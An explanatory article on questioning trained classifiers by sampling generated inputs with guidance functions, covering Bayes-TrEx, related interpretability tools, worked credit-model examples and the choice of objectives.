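# Questioning a trained classifier with generated inputs: objectives, sampling and what the answers show

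## What it means to question a trained classifier with generated inputs

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and gives a probability to each class in a fixed list. One way to study a trained classifier is to choose a behaviour, such as splitting the probability about equally between two classes, and have a program generate inputs that produce it. The classifier stays unchanged and only turns inputs into probabilities, as it does in ordinary use. An analyst can then look for patterns in the generated inputs, which may number from a few dozen to several thousand. Researchers figuratively describe this as questioning the model, with the chosen behaviour as the question and the collection of inputs as the answer.

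### A credit model with two features

Suppose a lender wants to sort applicants into "good" and "bad" credit risks, and knows how many credit inquiries other lenders made about each applicant in the past six months and how many months have passed since the applicant last opened an account. Both features come from the FICO data, a public set of 10,459 applications for home equity credit lines. Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025) trained several classifiers on these data in *Generating Samples to Question Trained Models*. The data have 23 features, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic by hand.

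For each applicant the model computes one number per class. Engineers call these numbers logits, and a standard formula, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Let the logit for "bad" always be zero. Let the logit for "good" start at 1, lose 0.5 for every inquiry and gain 0.05 for every month. The numbers 1, −0.5 and 0.05 are the model's parameters. Four applicants then come out like this:

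| Inquiries | Months since last new account | Probability of "good" | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 1,980 | 0.50 | 0 |

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Here it is the straight line where an applicant's number of inquiries equals two plus a tenth of the number of months.

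Nobody fits the description in the last row, which requires 200 credit checks in half a year and no new account for 165 years, but the model still produces a probability. A classifier's input space is everything it can accept, and most problems with generated inputs arise because that space includes inputs that never occur.

The parameters come from training. An engineer collects records of past applicants whose outcomes are known and chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's probabilities fit those outcomes. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The loss for the applicant in the first row is 0.31 if the applicant turned out to be a good risk and 1.31 if not. Training adjusts the parameters until the average loss over these applicants is low.

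### Training turned around

During training, the engineer holds the data fixed and searches for parameters. To question the model with generated inputs, the engineer instead holds the parameters fixed and searches for inputs. Kıral and colleagues designed their framework around this symmetry. Neural-network software can already compute how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. The same software can compute how a score would change if each feature of the input moved a little, so searching over inputs needs no new tools.

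An engineer searching for parameters generally wants one good set to put into use, while someone searching for inputs to study the model wants many, because a single input may show the behaviour for an accidental reason.

We don't need to search for the two-feature model's boundary, because a line of algebra gives all of it. But the small neural network that Kıral and colleagues trained on the FICO data takes all 23 features and has several thousand parameters, and nobody can work out its boundary by reading them. The procedure for a model like that has five steps, which the two-feature model can still illustrate.

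1. The analyst states the behaviour precisely. "Which applicants are hard to classify?" is too loose. "Which applicants get a probability of about 0.5 of being a good risk?" will do.

2. The analyst writes the question as a guidance function, which gives every possible input a score that is low where the behaviour is present. For this question the score can be the distance of the probability from 0.5, the last column of the table. Computing the score means running the classifier on the input.

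3. The analyst decides which inputs may appear in the answer. Limits of 0 to 10 inquiries and 0 to 80 months would exclude the 165-year applicant, whose score is otherwise perfect.

4. A program draws a sample from the permitted inputs according to one rule: the lower the score, the higher the probability of appearing. Inputs with middling scores turn up now and then. Inputs with bad scores seldom do.

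5. The analyst reads the sample, puts any pattern into words and tests it on real inputs. In the toy case the sampled applicants would lie in a strip running from two inquiries and a brand-new account up to ten inquiries and 80 months. That suggests a rule (the longer since the last new account, the more inquiries it takes to put the model in doubt), and the lender can check the rule against applicants on file.

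Kıral and colleagues generated inputs to which their FICO network assigned probabilities near 0.5, and found that values of three to five on the feature recording past delinquency were on the boundary between good and bad risks. They leave it to a credit specialist to decide whether this boundary is sensible. The sample describes the model, so finding out whether such applicants actually repay about half the time requires repayment records.

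For images, step 3 determines whether a person can make sense of the answer. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for images that classifiers of handwritten digits would assign to a chosen digit, without requiring the images to be realistic. Two of the classifiers were modern image networks with validation accuracies of 95.7% and 99.8%. For every digit, the search found images with a probability of at least 0.9 for that digit and at most 0.1 for any other, but these images look like random noise. Only with the simplest network, which had a single layer, did the images still bear some resemblance to digits. The experiment shows that a correct answer to "which images count as a 3?" can be useless to the person who asked, but it doesn't estimate what share of the input space meets these probability thresholds.

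### Another meaning of "probing"

Kıral and colleagues first called the score a "probing function" and described their work as probing trained models. They later retitled the paper *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior* and renamed the score a "guidance function". The new name is less confusing because most people who study neural networks use "probe" to mean something else.

The term "probe" usually means a small second classifier. In the method Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, a researcher runs inputs through the original model, records the activations (the numbers an intermediate layer produces), and trains the second classifier to predict some property from them. In Belinkov's example, the original model labels the sentiment of a text, and the probe is trained to predict parts of speech from that model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),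 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count probes among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

A probe might test whether a middle layer of a credit network contains information about an applicant's age. High accuracy would be evidence that it does, but would not show whether the network uses the information in its predictions, which Belinkov treats as a main limitation of probing. Probing also has subtler problems. For example, a probe may memorise its training examples, in which case its results reveal more about the probe than about the network.

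Guided generation avoids these problems because it involves no second classifier and no record of activations. It produces a set of inputs with their outputs, which shows the classifier's behaviour but not the computation in between. An analyst who finds that inquiries matter near the boundary still does not know which layer or unit is responsible.

### Where the method came from

The sampling half of the idea has a precedent in psychology. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), Sanborn and Griffiths wanted to map people's mental categories. A participant saw two objects, one representing the current position of a random walk and the other a proposed next position, and picked the one that belonged to a named category. The chosen object became the walk's next position. If participants pick each object in proportion to its probability under their category, the positions the walk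 visits in the long run follow the participant's own distribution for that category. Statisticians call this type of walk Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

Sanborn and Griffiths tested the procedure on a category they had taught participants, fish from a fish farm, whose heights followed a known bell curve. For the 40 people whose data they kept, the average heights were close to the true ones, but the spread tended to be too wide. They had recruited 50 people and dropped eight whose walks had not settled, so the result applies to cases in which the sampling ran properly. They then used stick figures with nine adjustable dimensions, and recovered recognisable giraffes, horses, cats and dogs from one participant's choices. Their contribution was to treat a category as a distribution of objects and to sample from it using only simple choices.

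Work of this kind on neural networks began with single images. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) asked what one unit responds to. They started from random pixels, kept the network's parameters fixed, and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the unit's activation. This avoided searching the data for the images that activate the unit most, which would have required someone to decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common. From nine random starts, most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern, which surprised the researchers because nothing in the mathematics guarantees it.

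The search over inputs comes from this technique, activation maximisation. Its weakness is that it finds extremes, and Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020) point out in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* that real images seldom drive a unit near its maximum. They collected varied images that excite a unit to a level within a chosen range. For a unit that responds to volcanoes, images from the high range showed plenty of lava and smoke, while those from the low range showed volcanoes with much less of either.

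*Generating Class-conditional Images with Gradient-based Inference* (Xu, Acuña and Duvenaud, 2016) uses both gradient search and MCMC sampling with a fixed classifier and a fixed generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. Maximising the probability of a class tended to produce garish, over-saturated images, which Xu and colleagues call super-stimuli, unless they also confined the generator's input to ranges typical of the class. Sampling produced more varied scenes, such as a beacon with a sunset behind it or a lipstick among other make-up. The evidence that sampling improves realism is weaker than the evidence that it improves variety. A network trained to spot synthetic images rated samples drawn without the confinement as less natural, on average, than images maximised with it. Sampling also took 6,000 steps, compared with 200 for maximisation in earlier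 work.

### Energy learned from data, energy written by a person

Guidance functions are closely related to energy-based models. An energy function gives every input a number, and low energy means high probability, as in step 4 above. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that an ordinary classifier already contains such a function. Adding 100 to every logit doesn't change the class probabilities, so classification doesn't use the overall size of the logits. They used this size to represent how likely the input itself is, with larger logits meaning a more likely input.

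Ordinary training doesn't constrain that quantity, so they had to train for it. Their procedure keeps the usual loss, but also lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. The resulting network could also generate images, and it reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 95.8% for a comparable plain classifier.

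A guidance function follows the same mathematics but serves a different purpose. Grathwohl and colleagues learn the energy from data because they want the samples to imitate the data. In guided generation, the user writes the energy, and imitation is at most a side condition. An energy-based model of credit applicants should mostly produce typical applicants. With the score from step 2, the sampler should mostly produce applicants near the boundary, even if hardly anyone like them has ever applied. The user can ask a new question by writing a new function, without retraining. However, there is no obvious standard for judging the sample. One can compare images from an energy-based model with real photographs, but there is no set of real applicants that a sample of borderline cases ought to match.

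In 2020 Serena Booth, Yilun Zhou, Ankit Shah and Julie Shah introduced Bayes-TrEx, a method that uses sampling to inspect classifiers. It takes a distribution of realistic inputs and a target confidence, and finds inputs from that distribution that the classifier labels with that confidence. A medium target yields ambiguous images from the border between two classes, while a high one can turn up images that the classifier assigns to the wrong class with a probability close to one. Booth and her co-authors tested the method on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and computer-generated scenes of simple objects. They contributed the focus on the classifier's errors and uncertainty, and the requirement that the inputs be plausible.

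A person can also ask about behaviours other than confidence. The framework that Kıral and colleagues first posted in February 2025 works for any question that someone can write as a score over inputs. They give scores for inputs that receive a chosen label, inputs near the decision boundary, inputs whose class would flip if the parameters shifted slightly, and inputs on which two models disagree. They also apply the framework to models that predict a quantity, such as a house price, and to random forests, whose predictions change in jumps and so have no slope for a search to follow.

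## When to generate inputs rather than inspect data or feature attributions

Generating inputs takes more work than looking through existing ones, and many questions about a classifier don't need it. For example, the two-feature credit model assigns a 0.27 probability of being a good risk to an applicant with six inquiries and 20 months since the last new account. The lender might ask why the probability is so low, what would raise it, which past records are responsible, or how often the model is wrong. Tools that take less work answer all of these questions, and each starts from an input or a dataset that the lender already has.

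### Explaining one prediction

Feature attribution scores how much each feature of one input contributed to the prediction. SHAP, a well-known method, takes the difference between this prediction and an average one and divides it among the features. It adds the features in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Suppose the average applicant has two inquiries and 40 months, which gives a logit of 2. The applicant above has a logit of −1. Four extra inquiries account for 2 points of the 3-point difference, and 20 fewer months account for the other 1. These scores explain this applicant's result but don't show the lender which other applicants are near the decision boundary.

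LIME gets its scores by altering the input. For a photograph, it divides the image into segments, makes many copies with some segments greyed out or blurred, and records the classifier's probability for each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the probability based on which segments were altered, and uses the formula's coefficients as the scores. In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) object that photographs with grey patches are unlike anything in the real data, so the scores may only describe how the classifier reacts to the patches. They replace the patched copies with realistic variations of the whole image from a generative model, which must be trained on the classifier's training data or similar data.

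POMELO therefore also generates inputs, but it has to keep them close to the original image because they are used to explain that image. Ademi and colleagues also want the variations to be diverse, and found a trade-off between diversity and closeness. Someone looking for every kind of input that produces a behaviour has no original image to stay close to.

Saliency maps are attributions for images, drawn as heat maps of how much each pixel matters to the prediction. Many methods compute them from the gradient of the class score.

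A counterfactual is a changed version of one input that gets a different prediction, usually the closest such version. With three inquiries instead of six, the applicant would have a probability of 0.62. Waiting until 41 months after the last new account would also change the prediction, but barely, with a probability of 0.51. Which change is smaller depends on how many months count as equal to one inquiry. A single counterfactual gives the applicant something to aim for but leaves out the other changes that would work.

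Kıral and colleagues sampled many counterfactuals for one person in US census data, a Black woman from Latin America whom a logistic regression model predicted to earn less than $50,000. They asked for similar records with a prediction above $50,000 and set limits on age, education and working hours. In most of the sampled records, her sex had changed to male and her region to Western Europe. They took this as a sign that both features significantly influence the model, and as a reason to ask about bias.

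The sample is a reason to ask that question, but it is poor evidence of how much sex matters. The model's coefficients are about −1.375 for female and −1.243 for male. If each applies to a feature that is either 0 or 1, switching from female to male raises the odds of a high-income prediction by only about 14%. A change can appear in most of the counterfactuals because it adds little distance under the chosen measure, even if it has little effect on the prediction. An attribution for the original record would show the size of the effect directly.

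### Looking through the data

Inspecting the training data can reveal missing groups, odd values and wrong labels. The lender might find that hardly any past applicants had ten inquiries, which is a reason to distrust the model's predictions for such people. But the records don't show what the model predicts for them, because two models can learn different things from the same data.

Influence functions estimate how a particular prediction would change if one training record counted for slightly more or less, without retraining the model for every record. Ranking the records by influence can lead an analyst from a strange prediction to, say, a mislabelled case, but the analyst has to find the strange prediction first.

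A surrogate model summarises the whole classifier. It is a simple model, often a small decision tree, trained to copy the classifier's predictions on a dataset. LIME's linear formula is a surrogate too, but only for the neighbourhood of one input. A tree that agrees with the classifier on 99% of applicants may be a good summary and still omit how the classifier behaves on the other 1%. Nothing guarantees that the tree will agree with the classifier on inputs outside the dataset.

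The most direct approach is to run the classifier on a test set, labelled examples that the engineer kept out of training, and pick out the cases that show the behaviour. These inputs are real and their correct labels are supposedly known, but the search can only find cases that someone collected.

### What 10,000 test images contained

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, measured how much this drawback matters. They compared sampling with searching the test sets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Each dataset has ten classes, which form 45 possible pairs, and a test set of 10,000 images.

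They first looked for ambiguous images, those for which the classifier gave each of two classes a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The MNIST test set had 12, covering 10 pairs of classes, while sampling found them for 38 pairs. The Fashion-MNIST test set had 162, but these covered only 12 pairs, while sampling found them for 28. A test set can therefore contain many ambiguous images and still have none for most pairs of classes.

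Some of those boundaries may be empty because real objects don't fall there. When Booth and colleagues sampled images between "T-shirt" and "trousers", most had short sleeves at the top and two separate legs at the bottom. These images help show which features the classifier uses, but few real garments look like them. They also came from a generator that tends to produce blurry images. With a sharper, more realistic generator, sampling rarely succeeded, and Booth and colleagues concluded that the classifier seldom gives ambiguous predictions on such images. The 12 test images also suggest that real digits rarely come near the boundaries. The test set gave a fair idea of how rarely this happens, although sampling showed more of the boundaries themselves.

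Booth and colleagues then collected confident errors, meaning test images for which the classifier gave at least 0.85 confidence to a class other than the labelled one. There were 84 in MNIST and 802 in Fashion-MNIST. They relabelled all 84 digits by hand and judged that 60 had the wrong label, leaving 24 real mistakes by the classifier. For Fashion-MNIST they checked 93 of the 802. The main text lists 42 of these as mislabelled, but the appendix lists 52. The class-by-class counts of real mistakes add up to 41, which fits the higher figure (93 − 52 = 41).

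The MNIST count conflicts with a larger study of label errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag the 100 MNIST test images whose labels disagreed most with a classifier's predictions. Five crowd workers then checked each image. The study counted an image as mislabelled if fewer than three workers agreed with its label, and only 15 of the 100 images met that criterion.

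The algorithm may have missed some errors, so 15 is a minimum. But a true figure of 60 is hard to believe, because the algorithm looks for the same sort of image that Booth and colleagues were relabelling. Five independent judgements per image also seem more reliable than one research team's relabelling. If the number is near 15, then at least about 69 of the 84 were real mistakes by the classifier, and the MNIST test set is a much better source of confident errors than Booth and colleagues thought. Their general warning about labels still holds, since Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in about 6% of the validation labels of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

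The third comparison had no labelling problem because CLEVR consists of computer-generated scenes whose contents are known exactly. Among 15,000 test images, Booth and colleagues found 5 that the classifier confidently but wrongly classified as containing one sphere, 8 one cube, 15 one cylinder and none two cylinders. Sampling did produce confident two-cylinder errors, which is the clearest case in the paper of a failure that the test set lacked. The search was difficult, though, and the two-cylinder samples averaged a probability of only 0.55 against a target of 1.

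They also report that a classifier confidently labelled some generated bags as ankle boots, although the test results showed no bags in that category. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the classifier in the sampling experiment was trained without bags and had no "bag" class, whereas the test results appear to come from a classifier trained on all ten classes.

### Two circles and an empty region

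A test set can also fail to show a difference between two classifiers because no data exist where they differ. Kıral and colleagues illustrate this with two support vector machines, which are classifiers that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points of each class. The data lie on two circles, and the machines disagree in a region that contains no training points.

A version with round numbers shows how this can happen. Class A has many evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and class B has equally many on a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. Each machine gives every point in the plane a score, predicting A if the score is positive and B if it is negative.

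The first machine works with r², the squared distance from the centre, and learns the score (5 − 2r²)/3. This equals 1 on the inner circle and −1 on the outer one. The boundary is a circle of radius 1.58, and the machine assigns everything inside it to A. The centre scores 1.67, higher than any training point.

The second machine adds up contributions from all the training points, positive for A and negative for B, plus a constant. Each contribution shrinks with distance d in proportion to exp(−4d²). When the weights are again chosen to give exactly 1 on the inner circle and −1 on the outer one, the constant is about −0.34. It is negative to offset the A points, which are closer together on their smaller circle and so reinforce one another more. At the centre, the nearest training points are a full unit away and their contributions total only 0.17. Adding the constant gives −0.17, so the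 second machine assigns the centre to B.

Both machines classify every training point correctly, with identical scores. Testing them on new points from the same circles would not distinguish them either. A surrogate fitted to the scores on the training points would be the same for both machines, and an attribution for any of those points would start on one of the circles, where the predictions agree.

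The analyst has to search the whole plane for points that the machines put in different classes. These points fill a disc of radius 0.28 around the centre and a thin ring between radius 1.42 and radius 1.58. A sampler that drew uniformly from these two regions would place about one in seven points in the disc and the rest in the ring.

The disagreement between the two machines affects predictions only if some new points fall off the two circles. If points fall near the centre, the choice of machine decides their class, and the engineer could not have foreseen this from the old data. The same problem can arise with two credit models, where the regions without data are much harder to picture.

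### Finding an input, then explaining it

An analyst who has generated a puzzling input can pass it to an attribution method. Booth and colleagues describe this as a two-stage pipeline of finding interesting inputs and then explaining the classifier's response. They point out that most research concerns the second stage and uses inputs from the test set.

One generated CLEVR scene contained only cylinders and cubes, but the classifier gave a 97.1% probability that it contained one sphere. A saliency map highlighted a small red cylinder. When Booth and colleagues removed that cylinder, the probability fell to 0.1%. Another scene contained three cylinders and two spheres, but the classifier gave a 93.5% probability that it contained one cube. The saliency map also highlighted a red cylinder in this scene. They removed each of the five objects in turn, and removing the highlighted cylinder had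 the largest effect, reducing the probability to 29.0%.

The saliency maps were sometimes wrong. Booth and colleagues also generated scenes with cones, a shape absent from the training data, and in one scene the classifier wrongly detected a sphere. The saliency map mainly highlighted a red cone and a blue cylinder, but removing either left the prediction unchanged. The object responsible was a grey cone that the map had barely highlighted. They could find this out because a program draws the scenes from a list of objects, which makes objects easy to delete. Checking a saliency map on an ordinary photograph takes more effort because someone has to fill in the space left by the deleted object.

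### When existing data are the better choice

Test data show what a classifier does in use and how often, provided they resemble the inputs it will receive. Generated inputs need not resemble those inputs and may never occur in practice. Kıral and colleagues list this as a limitation of their framework, because features constrain one another in ways the sampler doesn't account for.

In their wine experiment, for example, the classifier uses 13 chemical measurements to predict which of three Italian regions a wine comes from. In the real data, the average ash content is between 2.44 and 2.46 for all three regions, but the 50 generated wines average 1.83. They also have more proline, an amino acid, and a paler colour than the average wine from any region. Each value might be possible by itself, but a winemaker would have to say whether a wine could combine them.

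Computing time is another reason to look at existing data first. Booth and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each MNIST question at 1.18 seconds per step, or about 40 minutes on one graphics card, whereas a small network can classify 10,000 test images in seconds. Sampling speed depends on the model and the sampler, and Kıral and colleagues completed each experiment within minutes on a laptop. If the test set already has several dozen varied examples of the behaviour, there may be no need to generate more. Generation is worth the extra time when the test set has very few cases, when those cases miss many kinds of example, as with the 162 clothing images that covered only 12 of the 45 pairings, or when the concern is inputs that nobody has collected yet.

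A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the classifier is sound. Booth and colleagues compare this to ordinary software testing, where a program can pass every test and still have defects. They worry that engineers and users might trust a classifier too much after such a search.

Generated inputs can also reveal private training data. A classifier may respond differently to records it has memorised, and a generator trained on confidential records may reproduce parts of them. A lender or hospital should therefore protect the generated sample as carefully as the original records until someone has checked it for close copies.

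| Question | Suitable tool | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this input get this prediction? | Feature attribution | The input |
| What change would alter the prediction? | Counterfactual, or a sample of them | The input and a measure of distance |
| Which training records influenced the prediction? | Influence functions | The input and the training data |
| What simple rule roughly matches the classifier on these data? | Surrogate model | A dataset |
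| How often is the classifier wrong in use? | Test set | Representative inputs with reliable labels |
| Which inputs, collected or not, would produce this behaviour? | Generated inputs | A guidance function and limits on the inputs |
| Where do two classifiers disagree outside the data? | Generated inputs | Both classifiers and limits on the inputs |

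## Writing the question as a function over inputs

Kıral and colleagues use one general form for most guidance functions, whether the analyst is looking for applicants who put the credit model in doubt or for those whom it treats differently from a rival model:

G(x) = ∫ ℓ(y_θ(x), ŷ(x)) q(θ) dθ + R(x)

Here x is an input, and y_θ(x) is the model's prediction for it with parameters θ. The target ŷ(x) is the prediction the analyst wants to see, and the loss ℓ measures how far the model's prediction is from it. The integral averages this loss over q, a distribution of parameter values. R(x) is a penalty that depends on the input but not on the classifier, such as a penalty for differing from a particular applicant.

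An analyst usually has a single trained model, with parameters θ*. In that case there is nothing to average, and G(x) is ℓ(y_θ*(x), ŷ(x)) + R(x).

The sampler gives each input a weight proportional to exp(−G(x)/τ), where τ is a positive number called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, an input that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times less likely to appear.

### A chosen class, or doubt between classes

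The simplest target is a fixed label, such as "good". With cross-entropy as the loss, G is the negative logarithm of the probability of "good". In the two-feature credit model, the logit is 1 − 0.5 × inquiries + 0.05 × months. Of two applicants with 20 months each, the one with two inquiries has G = 0.31 and the one with six has G = 1.31, so the first is more likely to appear in the sample.

The average over q matters when the analyst has several plausible versions of a model, perhaps from repeated training runs. If two versions each give an input a 0.9 probability of being good, the input's average loss is 0.11. If one version gives 0.99 and the other 0.5, the average is 0.35. The sample will therefore tend to contain inputs that all the versions put in the chosen class.

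To find inputs near the decision boundary, Kıral and colleagues use the distance between the model's output and a cut-off, raised to a power of at least 1. A lender that accepts only applicants scoring above 0.7 should set the cut-off at 0.7 rather than 0.5, because that is where its decisions change.

With more than two classes there is no single cut-off. One alternative is negative entropy, the sum of f log f over the class probabilities f, which is lowest when every class has the same probability. With ten classes, it is −2.30 for an even ten-way split and −0.69 for an even split between two classes. At a temperature of 1, an image with the ten-way split therefore gets five times the weight of one with the two-way split. This makes negative entropy a poor choice for studying the boundary between two particular classes, such as 4s and 9s.

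### A stated confidence

In Bayes-TrEx, the analyst specifies the class probabilities that the classifier should give, such as 0.6 for an 8 and 0.4 for a 9. Booth and colleagues explain that a sampler can't require an exact match, because matching inputs usually make up such a small part of the input space that a random step will almost never land on one. All other inputs have zero probability, so there is no slope to guide the sampler toward a match.

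They soften the condition by pretending that each of the classifier's probabilities comes with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. An input then gets more weight the more likely it is that its noisy probability would equal the target. For one class with probability f(x) and target p, that likelihood is proportional to

exp(−(f(x) − p)² / 2σ²)

This has the form exp(−G) with

G(x) = (f(x) − p)² / 2σ²

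so the Bayes-TrEx objective is a squared error, sampled at a temperature of 1. Booth and colleagues set σ to 0.05 in all their experiments, which makes G equal to 200 times the squared miss. A miss of 0.05 gives G = 0.5 and multiplies the input's weight by exp(−0.5), or 0.61. A miss of 0.2 gives G = 8 and a factor of about 0.0003. Small misses are therefore common in the sample, while large ones are very rare unless almost all the available inputs miss by that much.

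When the analyst sets targets for several classes, the squared errors are added together. Bayes-TrEx also multiplies the weight by the probability of the input under a distribution of realistic data. In the general form, this corresponds to a penalty R(x) equal to the negative logarithm of that probability.

The shape of the noise matters too. In *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020) had softened the condition with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random probabilities that add up to one. They tested it on drawings of a triangle on top of a rectangle, which look like a house if the rectangle is wide and a rocket if it is narrow. For drawings with a target of 0.5, they set the concentration, which controls how tightly the random probabilities cluster, to 10. With that setting, missing the target by 0.05 multiplies a drawing's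 weight by 0.95, and missing it by 0.2 multiplies the weight by 0.40, so the condition is much looser than in Bayes-TrEx.

It is also off-centre for extreme targets. With a target of 0.999 and a concentration of 10 again, the formula gives the most weight to drawings with a confidence of about 0.98, and a drawing at 0.95 still gets around 60% of the maximum weight. This may be why the generated houses, whose target was 0.999, had an average confidence of only 0.949.

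Bayes-TrEx uses two conditions for ambiguity between two chosen classes. The difference between their probabilities should be 0, and the smaller of the two should exceed the highest probability of any other class by 0.5. The first condition alone would accept an image that is clearly a 3 if the classifier gave both 1 and 7 a probability of 0.01. The second condition rules that image out because 0.01 is far below the probability for 3.

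### Small changes to the parameters

Kıral and colleagues also ask which inputs would change class if the model's parameters were slightly different. The target is the opposite of the trained model's prediction, and q is a bell curve centred on the trained parameters. A program approximates the average by running the input through many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its parameters. If the loss is 0 when a copy predicts the opposite class and 1 when it doesn't, G is the share of copies that keep the original class.

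This can find different inputs from a search near the decision boundary, because the same change in the parameters affects some inputs more than others. In the two-feature model, suppose each copy adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the three parameters. The model multiplies one parameter, including its noise, by the number of inquiries and another by the number of months. The logit then varies across copies with a standard deviation of 0.02 × √(1 + inquiries² + months²).

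| Inquiries | Months | Probability of "good" | Logit | Standard deviation of logit | Copies that change the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.44 | −0.25 | 0.12 | 2% |
| 10 | 60 | 0.27 | −1 | 1.22 | 21% |

The second applicant is further from the boundary but changes class about ten times as often. This applicant's prediction is the sum of two large effects that nearly cancel, −5 for the inquiries and +3 for the months, so a small error in either parameter can change the class. Kıral and colleagues note that sensitive inputs are especially likely to lie far from the boundary in non-linear models. They found that the two questions gave different samples for their FICO network, most visibly in the number of recent inquiries.

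The result depends on how much noise each parameter gets. Noise of 0.02 is 40% of the months parameter but only 4% of the inquiries parameter, so applicants with many months look sensitive partly because of the units. Rescaling both features to the same range before adding noise would make the comparison fairer.

The choice of loss is even more important. Kıral and colleagues leave it open in their formula. Cross-entropy, which seems a natural choice, reverses the order in this example. The average cross-entropy against "good" is 0.83 for the first applicant and 1.45 for the second, so the sampler would favour the applicant who hardly ever changes class. This happens because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logit (it curves upwards). When the logit varies, moves in the wrong direction increase the loss more than equally large moves in the right direction decrease it. In a logistic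 regression with noise centred on the trained parameters, more sensitivity therefore always means a higher average cross-entropy. A neural network's logits need not average to their original values, so the same ordering isn't guaranteed there, but a loss that counts changes of class avoids the problem in either case.

### Disagreement between two models

To compare two models, the analyst can use one model's prediction to set the target for the other. With two classes, the first model's target is 1 minus the second model's prediction, so G is low where the two models predict opposite classes.

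Kıral and colleagues did this for two models of the FICO credit data. One was a logistic regression, like the two-feature example, and the other was an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. XGBoost had an accuracy of 71.8% and logistic regression 70.5%, and they made the same prediction for 94.5% of the test records.

Let p be the logistic regression's probability of "good" and t be XGBoost's prediction, with 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad". With cross-entropy as the loss, and leaving out any penalty, the guidance function is

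G(x) = −(1 − t) log p − t log(1 − p)

If XGBoost predicts "bad", the second term vanishes and G is −log p. An applicant with p = 0.9 then scores 0.11, one with p = 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with p = 0.1, on whom the models confidently agree, scores 2.30. If XGBoost predicts "good", the first term vanishes instead. The sampler needs a slope only from the logistic regression, which is useful because the output of decision trees changes in jumps.

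The models disagreed on 90.1% of the generated sample, compared with 5.5% of the test records. The function may partly explain why they agreed on the other 9.9%. If t is XGBoost's probability rather than its predicted class, G hardly distinguishes weak agreement from weak disagreement. For example, an applicant with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.60 scores 0.72, while one with 0.60 and 0.40 scores 0.67. At the temperature of 0.1 used for this run, the first gets 64% of the second's weight.

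Kıral and colleagues single out the number of credit accounts opened in the past year. In the generated sample, this number was often between 12 and 15, which is outside the distribution of the test data, so the test set could not have shown this disagreement. They illustrate the disagreement with applicants whom XGBoost predicts to be bad risks and logistic regression predicts to be good ones. A likely cause is how the two models handle unusual values. Each additional account always changes the logistic regression's logit by the same amount, but a decision tree's output stops changing once the number of accounts passes the last threshold in the tree.

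The sample doesn't show which model is right about these applicants, and the test records give only a rough idea. If both accuracies refer to the same records, XGBoost alone must have been right on about 3.4% of them and logistic regression alone on about 2.1%. This modest advantage for XGBoost may not carry over to people with a dozen new accounts.

### More than two classes, and predictions of a quantity

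"1 minus the prediction" works only when there are two classes. Suppose two models classify images of the ten digits, and the second gives an image probability 1 of being a 3. Subtracting each of its probabilities from 1 gives a target of 0 for the 3 and 1 for each of the other nine digits. These values sum to 9, so they are not a probability distribution. Cross-entropy against this target is lowest, at 19.8, when the first model spreads its probability evenly over the other nine digits. If the first model gives 0.92 to the 8, 0 to the 3 and 0.01 to each of the rest, the score is 36.9. If it gives 0.91 to the 3 and 0.01 to each of the others, the score is 41.4. A sampler minimizing this function would therefore favor images on which the first model's prediction is spread over the other nine digits, and would score confident disagreement almost as badly as agreement.

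It is better to name the class. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) compares two image classifiers by subtracting the probability that one gives to a chosen class from the probability that the other gives to it. It adjusts the inputs to an image generator to maximize this difference, which yields individual images rather than a sample from a distribution. The negative of this difference would serve as a guidance function.

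One comparison was between a classifier trained on labelled photographs and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. For the class "waffle iron", the search produced a picture of waffles, which CLIP labelled as a waffle iron. For "wooden spoon", it produced a spoon on a wooden table. CLIP made the same errors on real photographs matching these descriptions. It seems to react to parts of the class name, which would be hard to guess from its overall accuracy.

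Each search on the difference in one class covers only one direction, so a full comparison over 1,000 classes would need 2,000 searches. A large difference also doesn't mean that either classifier is right. In another comparison, Augustin and colleagues found pictures of empty wine glasses that one classifier labelled "goblet" and the other "red wine", and they judged both labels wrong.

Kıral and colleagues instead choose a label for each model and add the two losses. They searched for images that one network would classify as a 0 and another as a 1, and got shapeless figures with features of both digits. Cross-entropy encourages such compromises. The total loss is 1.39 when each network gives its chosen label a probability of 0.5, but 3.01 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.05, so an image that half satisfies both requests has a lower loss than one that fully satisfies only one.

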